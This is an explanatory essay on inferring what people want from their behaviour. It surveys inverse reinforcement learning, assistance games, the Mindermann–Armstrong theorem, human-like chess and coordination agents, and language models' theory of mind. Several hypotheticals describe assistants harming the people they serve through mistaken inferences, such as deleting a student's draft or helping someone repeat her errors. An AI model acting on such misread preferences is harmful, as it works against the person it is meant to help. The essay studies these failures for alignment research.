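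This works well for copying a driver on familiar roads, but it mostly avoids the problem of inferring what she wants. When an accident forces a choice between a slow smooth road and a fast jerky one, the weights she gives to speed and smoothness matter again. The machine also needs the right features. If the list of features leaves out whether passengers feel sick, the method doesn't ensure that the machine matches her on that.

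Ramachandran and Amir (2007) returned to Bayes' rule, applying it to reward functions instead of goals. Their method combines prior knowledge with an expert's actions to produce a probability for each possible reward function rather than a single answer.

With noisy choice, the all-zero reward is no longer a serious problem, provided that people who don't care behave randomly. If the woman between the cafés cared about nothing, she would then be as likely to step west as east, and the probability of 20 steps east in a row would be about one in a million. If she wanted the eastern café and β was 2, it would be about 8%, so steady behaviour is strong evidence against the all-zero reward. But someone out for a stroll might not care where she ends up and still walk in a straight line.

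The noise formula also depends only on the product of β and value, so a careful person with a mild preference looks the same as a careless person with a strong one. Formal proofs show that this kind of ambiguity extends far beyond this example.

Another remedy is to give the machine more than a record of behaviour. Quanta Magazine describes work by Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas in which people rank demonstrations by how good they are. The machine then looks for a reward function that explains the ranking, and it can perform much better than the people who gave the demonstrations. But someone has to supply the ranking, which is already a judgement about what people want.

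### Helping someone while unsure what they want

A person who wants help will usually do something to make her wishes clear. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley built this idea into assistance games, in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. The machine has to work out what she wants while helping her.

In an example from Quanta Magazine, a robot can book a woman an expensive hotel room, do nothing, or ask her first. The robot estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If every value in the range is equally likely, there is a 60% chance that she wants the room, and in those cases it is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for booking without asking. Russell and his colleagues proved that, in general,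 a robot in this position prefers to let the person decide unless it is certain what she would do.

That result relies on the person knowing her own interests. If she gives the wrong answer with probability p, regardless of what the room is worth to her, then asking is worth 18 − 26p. Once she is wrong more than about 31% of the time, the robot does better by booking the room without asking. So the error model affects whether the robot defers to her, as well as what it infers about her. Russell names irrational behaviour and changing preferences as two major challenges for the approach.

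For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person sees the plan of a house and starts to build it on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The assistant can place and break blocks too, but it can't see the plan. Each correct change adds 1 to both their scores, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

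The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It easily built a house when it could see the plan. Without the plan, most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead adapts AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero searches ahead through possible moves, which requires the rules and a definition of winning. AssistanceZero adds a network that predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next, and it searches ahead using those predictions.

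With a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158. The best PPO assistant built 7%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. If AssistanceZero had made the walls too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant would break the rest.

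The assistant relies heavily on its prior about which houses are likely. Picking one goal out of 10^400 takes about 1,330 bits, and a single action can provide at most about 14, because the player chooses from just over 20,000 actions. If every house were equally likely, the assistant would need to watch at least 90 or so actions to identify the right one. It can help much sooner because it trained on a collection of houses and learned what they tend to look like. The test houses were new to it but came from the same collection.

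Laidlaw and colleagues also needed a simulated person for the assistant to practise with during training. They compared several, including one that used pure optimisation. In the table, a lower prediction error means a closer match to real people's actions, and the last two columns give the share of the house that each builder finished alone.

| Builder | Prediction error | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
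|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, aiming only for reward | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded people | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

The pure optimiser had exact information about what the person wanted to build but still predicted her next actions poorly. It built far too quickly and didn't choose how to build the way a human would. This is a direct test of whether skill at reaching goals brings skill at predicting people, and in this game it did not.

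But fixing the problem took surprisingly little human data. The imitation models learned from 18 recorded sessions with five people, and adding a planner made the simulated builder work at close to human speed. So in this game, the extra information about human behaviour was separate from the optimiser but easy to collect.

Inferring what people wanted was easy partly because the researchers had already settled the hardest question. They knew that each person wanted a house that matched a plan, so the assistant only had to find out which plan. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots similarly, using written descriptions of tasks as the hidden goals and a second language model to judge whether the chatbot has completed them. Counting correct blocks can measure success for a house but not for a conversation, so the method would depend on how accurately the second model judges what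 the task's author wanted.

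## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

Every program that infers goals from actions needs a model of the errors people make, and a researcher usually has to choose that model. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a program cannot work out people's errors and wants together by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, however much behaviour it observes.

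### Three explanations of one habit

Suppose a woman always goes to café A and never to café B next door. Her behaviour is what her planner produces from her reward function:

p(R) = π

Here R is the reward function, p is the planner, and π is her policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. At least three pairs of planner and reward function fit her habit:

1. She is rational and wants café A.
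2. She is perversely irrational, always picks what she likes least, and wants café B.
3. She acts by reflex. Her planner sends her to café A whatever her reward function contains, and she wants nothing.

Watching her for another year won't help, because all three readings predict the same visits. Experiments won't help either. If café A doubles its prices and she switches to café B, the rational reading is that she dislikes paying more. The perverse reading is that she loves paying more but does the opposite of what she wants. On the reflex reading, the switch is another reflex. Any reward function fits her behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces exactly what she does.

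An assistant meant to help her would take her to café A on the rational reading and café B on the perverse one. On the reflex reading, it would have no reason to do anything. Suppose the café she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1. If the assistant picks the wrong one, she ends up 2 worse off than if it had picked the right one. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average whichever café she wants, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general version of this result. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the assistant does, there is at least one reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could.

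### Why simplicity doesn't help

Most people would dismiss the perverse and reflex readings as needlessly complicated. Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, often rescues learning programs from this sort of ambiguity. The theorem tests whether it does so here, using Kolmogorov complexity as the measure of simplicity:

1. Given any pair that fits, a short program can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
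2. Given the policy, a short program can build the reflex pair. Its planner always outputs the policy, and its reward function is zero everywhere.
3. Another short program can build a pair in which she wants exactly what she does. The reward function gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest score.
4. Reversing both parts of that pair gives a perverse version, in which she always takes the lowest-scoring action.
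5. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be.

Mindermann and Armstrong call these pairs degenerate. The pair in which she wants exactly what she does is probably right that she wants café A, but it also treats her mistakes as things she wants. If she leaves her umbrella on the bus, it implies that she wanted to leave it there. An assistant that accepted this pair would help her make such mistakes.

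If a woman leaves her umbrella behind, people would say that she wanted to keep it and forgot it. This explanation pairs what she wants with how she acts on it, including her errors. The pair people find reasonable has to produce the same behaviour as her policy, which describes what she does in each situation, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. It also has to separate her wants from her errors, which takes further information if the policy doesn't already determine which is which.

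Suppose the policy takes a billion bits to describe, a degenerate pair adds 1,000 bits, and the reasonable pair adds a million. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so it would favour the degenerate pair by a factor of 2^999,000. If the reasonable pair added only 3,000 bits, the factor would still be 2^2,000.

Even if the simplest planner and reward function that fit her behaviour were a reasonable pair, reversing both would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged and add very little code. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes what she wants from the exact opposite.

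In appendices to the paper, Mindermann and Armstrong consider some repairs. One is to count a program's running time as well as its length, but the reflex pair runs about as fast as the policy. Another is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That rules out the standard degenerate pairs, but other degenerate pairs can satisfy the requirement by treating behaviour as reflex in some situations and as perfect choice in others.

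### What the theorem does not show

The proof assumes that the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more observations of behaviour can't solve the problem. It also assumes a programming language in which the conversions between policies and pairs are short. Someone could invent a language that expresses the reasonable pair in a single symbol, but only if they already knew which pair was reasonable.

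The proof covers only the degenerate pairs and the mirror images. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex, but they don't prove it, partly because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable". They point out that a full account of someone's errors needs a lot of detail. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which choices are rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. They note that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

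The strongest of these arguments is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. If two people know exactly what someone did and still disagree about whether it was a mistake, at least one of them is relying on something besides the behaviour. The length of the search is weaker evidence, because a short program can be very hard to find.

The theorem also doesn't estimate how much information is missing. A gap of a few thousand bits would be enough to make a simplicity prior fail, so its failure doesn't show that the gap is large. The theorem doesn't limit how well a machine can predict people either, since every pair that fits makes the same predictions. A machine could predict exactly when the woman will buy coffee, and what advertisement would make her buy more, without any basis for saying whether she wants it.

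### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar difficulty in a 2015 essay. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given a table of everything that person would do after any possible sequence of experiences and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The problem is easy only in the sense that data and computing are not obstacles, and Christiano considers it wide open.

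Using the table alone would be enough for some purposes, since a system that copies an expert driver will drive like an expert. But people also want machines to do better than experts. Suppose a city planner always underestimates what bridges will cost. Including this habit makes a model of the planner more accurate, and a perfect model repeats it every time. To improve on the planner, a machine must distinguish the parts of the planner's behaviour to keep from the parts to discard. The error model makes that distinction, so Christiano calls this model "the main affair".

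Ordinary machine learning doesn't produce such a model by itself, because it scores models by how well they predict. Studying the brain might not settle the matter either. Christiano suspects that the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which people don't want an assistant to maximise for them.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) provides a small demonstration. The researchers simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around grids that contained rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to random slips. The researchers trained a neural network to infer each agent's planning method and rewards from its behaviour. They then measured how much of the available reward someone would collect by acting on the network's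 inferences.

The answer averaged 86% when the network began as a nearly rational planner and then adjusted itself to the data, and about 3% when it didn't begin that way. The network without that starting point had learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted, yet it was better at predicting behaviour. On new grids with the walls moved, it correctly predicted 72% of a perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the network that began nearly rational.

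### The cost of a wrong error model

Researchers can avoid the theorem by assuming a model of how people make mistakes, but they might choose the wrong model. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. People recognise that the student misjudged the time. A program that assumes the student overvalues short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing all night. It could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

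In the grid experiments, a wrong assumption about how the agent behaved could greatly reduce the reward collected. When an agent sometimes slipped at random, a program that assumed random slips inferred enough about the agent's goals to collect 91% of the available reward, while a program that assumed perfect planning collected 8.5%.

A bias does much less harm if the observer knows about it, and it can even be informative. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away no matter which reward is larger, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which reveals her preference.

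Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human error, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in any setting with a continuous range of actions, a person can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause a program to infer a badly wrong reward function. But the proof relies on a person who deviates from the model at precisely the actions the program observes, which is unlikely in practice.

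The encouraging result requires, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. The expected error in the inferred reward function is then at most proportional to the average error in the model of the person, so better models give a better guarantee. Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the program's model more like the real players, its estimate of the pad's location steadily improved. This is good evidence for that game, but the pad's location was the only number the program had to infer.

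Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and measure error by the distance between reward functions. Scores of 0.001 and −0.001 are very close but lead to opposite actions. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank the possible ways of behaving. By that measure, a program can be completely wrong about β, which represents how reliably a person picks the better action, and still get the ranking right. But an arbitrarily small error about how much the person discounts the future can lead to a very large error in the reward function.

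Behaviour leaves part of the reward function undetermined even when the planner is exactly right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the standard result that behaviour identifies a reward function only up to a term that depends on the person's situation. Suppose a reward function gives the woman about a million points for arriving at a café, then takes them back while she stays and when she leaves. The amounts cancel exactly at the rate at which she discounts the future, so they never affect what she does. But if the program's figure for that rate is off by 0.001, about 1,000 points are left over for every step she spends in the café, which could easily outweigh everything else she cares about.

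Nobody has wants like that, and the guarantee fails only because the program has to consider every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possibilities might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward function isn't excluded. The two teams' results are compatible, because small errors in the model often do little harm, but a researcher has to assume something about what people want to guarantee this. Skalse and Abate's longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that it will never be realistic to remove these errors completely, except possibly in very narrow domains.

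*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different genres of film. It compares two assumptions that a program could make about her. If the program assumes only that her choices become nearly as good as possible on average, it can copy her latest choice to find a genre that suits her about as well as her own choices do. But the paper proves that the program can't reliably learn how much she likes the other genres. It can learn how much she likes every genre if it assumes that she chooses according to the noise formula and that her estimates of her own tastes converge on the truth. The program sees only her choices in both cases, so what it can learn from them depends on which assumption it makes.

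### Adding other evidence

Besides acting, people explain themselves, complain, and regret what they did. The woman who lost her umbrella will probably say she didn't mean to, which seems to settle whether she wanted to lose it.

Strictly speaking, speech is behaviour too, so her complaint is already in Christiano's table. On the perverse reading, she complains when she is pleased. An observer can use the complaint as evidence only by assuming that people usually mean what they say about their wants. But this assumption is modest, and it lets the observer use a great deal of speech and writing as evidence. It doesn't cover people who lie or misunderstand themselves, though other evidence can often reveal these cases.

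Examining how a person's brain reaches a decision could also help. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to stay in the hand. She may want the money and think her cards are better than his. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. Someone who could read the calculation behind her decision could tell which motive she had, if its parts had accurate labels such as "chance of winning". A brain has no labels, so a scientist would first have to work out what its signals represent, partly by comparing them with what people say and do.

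Another option is to collect behaviour from people whose goals are already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on examples that paired behaviour with the correct reward, without telling it how the behaviour arose. The network came close to the best possible score on the grid problems that Shah and colleagues had used. The method works only if people behave the same way in training and in later use, and it needs the correct rewards to train on. Researchers can ask someone to reach a marked square, but they can't assign her the goals she has for her own life. For those, somebody would have to judge what she wants, and the network would learn that person's judgements.

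### When a rough answer is enough

Many useful systems don't need a full account of human error. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Drivers mostly know where they are going and want to get there without much trouble, so a simple model of their errors works well.

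Economists face the same problem when they use people's choices to evaluate policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which taxes new cars very heavily. The researchers inferred what buyers wanted from their behaviour under the existing tax, then simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on fuel, would leave most citizens better off. If Denmark made the change, sales figures would show how many cars people bought, but they couldn't confirm that people were better off, because that conclusion also assumes that buyers choose what is good for them.

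### Where the missing assumptions come from

People face the same ambiguity as machines, yet they often agree about what someone wants and when she has made a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which wants are likely and what counts as acting sensibly.

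The psychological evidence suggests some of the assumptions people use to infer wants from behaviour. Ten-month-olds seem to expect others to work harder for what they value more, which fits neither the perverse nor the reflex reading. People also project their own wants onto others, which gives them a default reward function. If they partly simulate other people, their own brains also provide a model of other people's mistakes, because they too forget umbrellas and underestimate how long a paper will take. So the way people infer desires does seem to supply the kind of information that the theorem shows is missing. This is a better argument for a separate problem than the bicycle errand or the Outcome Pump, because it applies even to a machine with perfect knowledge of people's behaviour.

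Engineers may not have to add very much. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, the assumption that agents are nearly rational made most of the difference, and anyone who already has a planner can write that assumption down briefly. Those experiments used small grids and agents with simple biases. Inferring what real people want would require a longer list of assumptions, but nobody has measured how long.

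Mindermann and Armstrong also say that people don't learn these assumptions from observation. That seems too strong if observation includes listening. Children hear adults say "he's only cross because he's tired" or "she didn't mean it", and each remark distinguishes what someone wants from an error in how they acted. A child who trusts such remarks can learn much of the rest from them. Written language contains many similar remarks, so a machine could learn from them too. Experiments could test whether language models have done so.

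Assumptions settle a case only where people share them. Two friends may disagree about whether the woman's late-night coffee is a mistake. A machine that had learned both friends' assumptions perfectly could predict what each would say but would still need a way to choose between their answers.

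## What game-playing systems show about optimising without human data

It is hard to test whether an optimiser learns about people unaided if it was trained on millions of pages of human writing. Some game-playing programs, however, learn without data from human games. They use self-play, which means they learn from the results of games against copies of themselves. Researchers can measure how well such a program plays and, separately, how well it predicts people or works with them. The Minecraft experiments made a similar comparison using recordings of only five people, whereas chess websites have recorded hundreds of millions of games.

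### Predicting people's chess moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested chess programs on games from Lichess, a website where players have an average rating of about 1500. They took 10,000 games from each of nine rating bands between 1100 and 1900 and counted how often a program chose the move the person had played. They left out the opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

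Stockfish, a champion engine that searches ahead and judges positions using rules from human experts, chose the same move as the human player 33 to 41% of the time. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero that learned from self-play, did so up to 46% of the time. A random legal move would match about 5% of the time, so being good at winning helps a lot in predicting the moves of people who also want to win.

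Weakening a chess engine doesn't make it play more like a human. Websites usually create easier opponents by limiting how far ahead Stockfish searches, but the versions that searched furthest were generally the best at predicting even weak players' moves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had some success modelling people as planners who stop searching early. That isn't enough in chess, because beginners don't play like strong players who have little time to think.

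Maia has the same kind of neural network as Leela, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained it to predict the next move in human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from one rating band. Each version was most accurate for players rated close to those it had trained on, matching about 51 to 53% of their moves. Letting Maia search ahead, as AlphaZero does, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

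Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine versions with a single model that takes both players' ratings into account. They compared it with the older programs on players of different strengths:

| Program | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 15 deep | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% | 40.4% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% | 44.0% |
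| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% | 51.3% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% | 53.3% |

Maia-2 predicts human moves more accurately than Leela, by about 12 percentage points for the weakest players and 6 for the strongest. Human data therefore helps most where people play worst. No program could reach 100% accuracy, because the same person doesn't always play the same move in the same position.

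The difference comes mainly from the training data. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used the same network design to predict human moves and to play strong chess. The network trained on human games, Maia-3, matched 57.1% of the moves in a separate set of Lichess games. The network trained on Leela's games against itself made Leela strong enough to beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

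The newest model also takes the clock as an input. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, report that it matched 57.88% of human moves under Maia-3's own test conditions, compared with 57.46% for Maia-3. When they included fast games and time scrambles, the figures were 56.79% and 55.45%. They also compared two smaller models that differed mainly in whether they had the clock as an input. In positions where players had less than 5% of their time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with the clock on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. The model without the clock therefore played better than people do when they are short of time.

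The goal in chess is known. Stockfish and Leela are built to win, which is also what the human player wants, yet they predict fewer than half of that player's moves. Maia learns from human games how people fall short of that goal. Stockfish and Leela became superhuman at chess without acquiring this kind of error model.

### When the other player is a partner

A chess engine can misjudge people without harm because an opponent's mistakes only help it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why a partner's mistakes can hurt a program that expects perfect play. Suppose the program assumes that its opponent will play perfectly and picks a move that guarantees 3 points. If the opponent makes a mistake, the program may get 7. Now suppose it has a partner and picks a move worth 8 points if the partner responds perfectly.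 If the partner makes a mistake, both of them may get only 1.

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The team earns 20 points each time the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it in a dish. The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players in half of those games. They then trained one agent with this imitation as its partner, a second by self-play, and a third in a group of three agents that learned together.

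Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one of the agents. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant. For this analysis, the researchers left out games in which people mostly got in the agent's way, apparently because those people wanted to see what it would do. With those games included, its advantage over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

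The self-play agents failed when habits that had worked with copies of themselves didn't suit other partners. In a kitchen with two pots, the agent used only the top one, so it stood waiting for its partner to collect soup from there while the partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it expected everyone to walk in one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

A few recorded games per kitchen were enough to improve on this, even though the imitation of human players was crude and sometimes got stuck. But the imitation was also more erratic than a self-play partner, so the agent trained with it may have benefited from meeting more varied situations, whether or not they resembled human play. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens.

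### Diplomacy among people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players can order their armies to support someone else's attack, and winning without such help is almost impossible. Researchers often use a version called "no-press", in which players can negotiate only through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned entirely from self-play. An agent built on human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but the paper reports that a single DORA underperformed against six agents built on human data. DORA was equally skilled both times, but its success depended on whether the other players played as it did.

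In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can provably find a strategy that, if the game is balanced, doesn't lose on average to any opponent. DORA, a self-play agent, was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. The full game has seven players who need each other's help, and there can be many stable ways to play it, each of which works only if the other players follow it too. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares this to language, since agents that developed a way of talking among themselves would almost certainly not arrive at English.

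Their own agent, Diplodocus, combines self-play with human data:

1. A network learns to imitate recorded human games. Its way of playing is called the anchor.
2. During self-play, the program scores each way of playing by

   expected game score − λ × distance from the anchor

3. A large λ keeps play close to what people do, while a λ near zero leaves only the aim of winning.
4. The program models the other players using a range of values for λ, but chooses its own moves with a low one. It therefore expects people to play like people while it plays to win.

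Bakhtin and colleagues entered four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. Seven equally good players would each have an average score of about 14%. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third. These averages have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so the gap between DORA and Diplodocus is convincing, but the order of the top few places is uncertain.

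The fourth agent, trained mainly to win against imitations of people, averaged 23%. Ordinary optimisation thus produced an agent that played well with people once training included imitations of them.

Starting from human data isn't enough if later training can erase what the agent learned from it. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested an agent that began as an imitation of people and then learned by unrestricted self-play. It got worse at predicting human moves as training went on. Against a mixed group of other programs it averaged 15%, barely better than DORA's 13%, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%. The anchor also helps with prediction. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that searching ahead predicts people's moves in chess and Go better than imitation alone if the search is penalised for straying from human play. Searching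 ahead made Maia's predictions worse, but that search had no such penalty.

### Coordinating with people without human data

Later work on Overcooked shows that an agent can learn to cooperate with people without any human data. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) describes Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with many self-play partners, including copies saved early in training, when they still played badly. People scored significantly higher with this agent than with one trained by self-play or one trained with an imitation of people, and they preferred it to both. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains an agent with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. Of the agents that 25 people tried in the ring-shaped kitchen, only the one trained this way beat the average score of an expert human partner.

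Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had suggested. Their agent learned only by self-play, in kitchens randomly generated from about 10^17 possibilities. A habit such as always using the top pot doesn't work when the pots' positions vary between kitchens, so the agent has to learn something more general, such as keeping out of its partner's way.

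Eighty people played with this agent and several others in two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored higher than the Fictitious Co-Play agent but lower than E3T, a method that learns to predict its partner's actions. Both of those had trained in the two kitchens. But people rated the new agent best overall as a partner, and it bumped into them least. In 100 other new kitchens, both Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero with unfamiliar artificial partners.

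Training agents in varied environments doesn't always stop them from forming habits that depend on familiar partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, studied a game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained in many layouts did well with familiar partners but worse with strangers. The researchers then trained an agent with many partners as well as many layouts, and had it predict what would happen next, which partly depends on what its partner does. In Overcooked, 73 people scored higher with this agent than with any of five alternatives, including those from Strouse and from Jha and colleagues. The agent had also learned to track how skilled its partner was. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) similarly reports that practice with varied, imperfect artificial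 partners prepares an agent to work with people.

These results are strong evidence that a machine can learn to work with people, at least to some extent, without human data. An optimiser can develop a basic model of other agents if its reward depends on them and they vary enough. However, the researchers decided what to vary, and they already knew that people differ in skill and may walk either way round a kitchen.

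In these experiments the agents also knew their partners' intended goal, which was to deliver as much soup as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a case in which the agent does not know what its partner wants. A person who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent keeps adding onions, which produces a worthless mixture. It had practised with partners who were good or bad at making onion soup, but with none who wanted something else. The paper proposes adding partners with other preferences to the training. Somebody then has to decide which preferences are possible, much as researchers have to list the possible goals in inverse planning.

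### From narrow programs to general ones

Self-play didn't reward Leela for learning how a 1100-rated player goes wrong, and none of its training games contained such a player. Its poor predictions show that a system can become superhuman at reaching a goal without learning much about people. The same may not be true of a general system, which would have to deal with customers, colleagues and rivals and would do better if it could predict them.

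The results from games best fit the idea that understanding people needs separate data, or at least suitable practice partners, rather than a different kind of learning. The same network design can become a champion engine or an imitation of a club player, depending on the games it learns from. A system trained on broad enough data may not need a separate set of human games. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, a general language model, to continue text rather than to play chess. Monroe and colleagues list it as matching 53.7% of people's moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 57.1% for Maia-3 on the same test.

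## What language models have learned about human wants

GPT-3.5 presumably learned to predict chess players' moves because its training text included records of their games. People have written far more about what they want than about chess, so a system that learns to predict all kinds of text may learn a good deal about human wants without anyone planning it.

### Why predicting text rewards a model of people

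The first and longest stage of a language model's training is a guessing exercise:

1. The model receives the beginning of a passage that a person wrote.
2. It gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word).
3. The training program looks up the word the writer really used and charges a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word.
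4. The program then adjusts the network slightly, so that the penalty would have been smaller.

Suppose a story reads, "Maya had an interview at eight the next morning, so when the waiter offered her coffee she", and the next word is "declined". A model that has learned only which words tend to follow an offer of coffee might give "declined" a probability of 0.2, for a penalty of 2.3 bits. A model that has also learned that people want to sleep before an interview, and that coffee keeps them awake, might give it 0.8, for a penalty of 0.3 bits. Training favours whatever changes to the network reduce the penalty in this way, and passages like this are extremely common.

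Learning what writers want also helps a model predict text. A tenant who spends three paragraphs describing a leaking roof, for example, probably wants the landlord to repair it, and knowing this makes the fourth paragraph easier to predict. Many texts contain remarks such as "she didn't mean it", which supply some of the assumptions that behaviour alone doesn't provide.

Training penalises a model only for errors in predicting what people write, though. If a patient never tells anyone that she would refuse a ventilator, training doesn't penalise the model for being wrong about her. A model can also improve its predictions by learning shallow patterns, such as that apologies tend to follow arguments, without representing what either person wants. Good text prediction is therefore a reason to expect some inference of desires, but it isn't enough to tell how much.

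### Tests borrowed from psychology

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models false-belief stories like the one about the boy and his toy plane, and reported that the newer models passed many of them. Tomer Ullman then showed in 2023 that small changes to such stories could make a model fail. In one story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If she can't see inside, she will expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model still answered that she expected chocolate. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave models and people a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and indirect requests, but worse at noticing when someone had been tactless by accident.

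In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that newer models known as reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, coped better with altered stories and reworded questions. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because a model might have read the originals during training. The researchers think the models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, rather than gaining a new way of reasoning about minds.

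*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task and found that their performance still varied widely from one kind to another.

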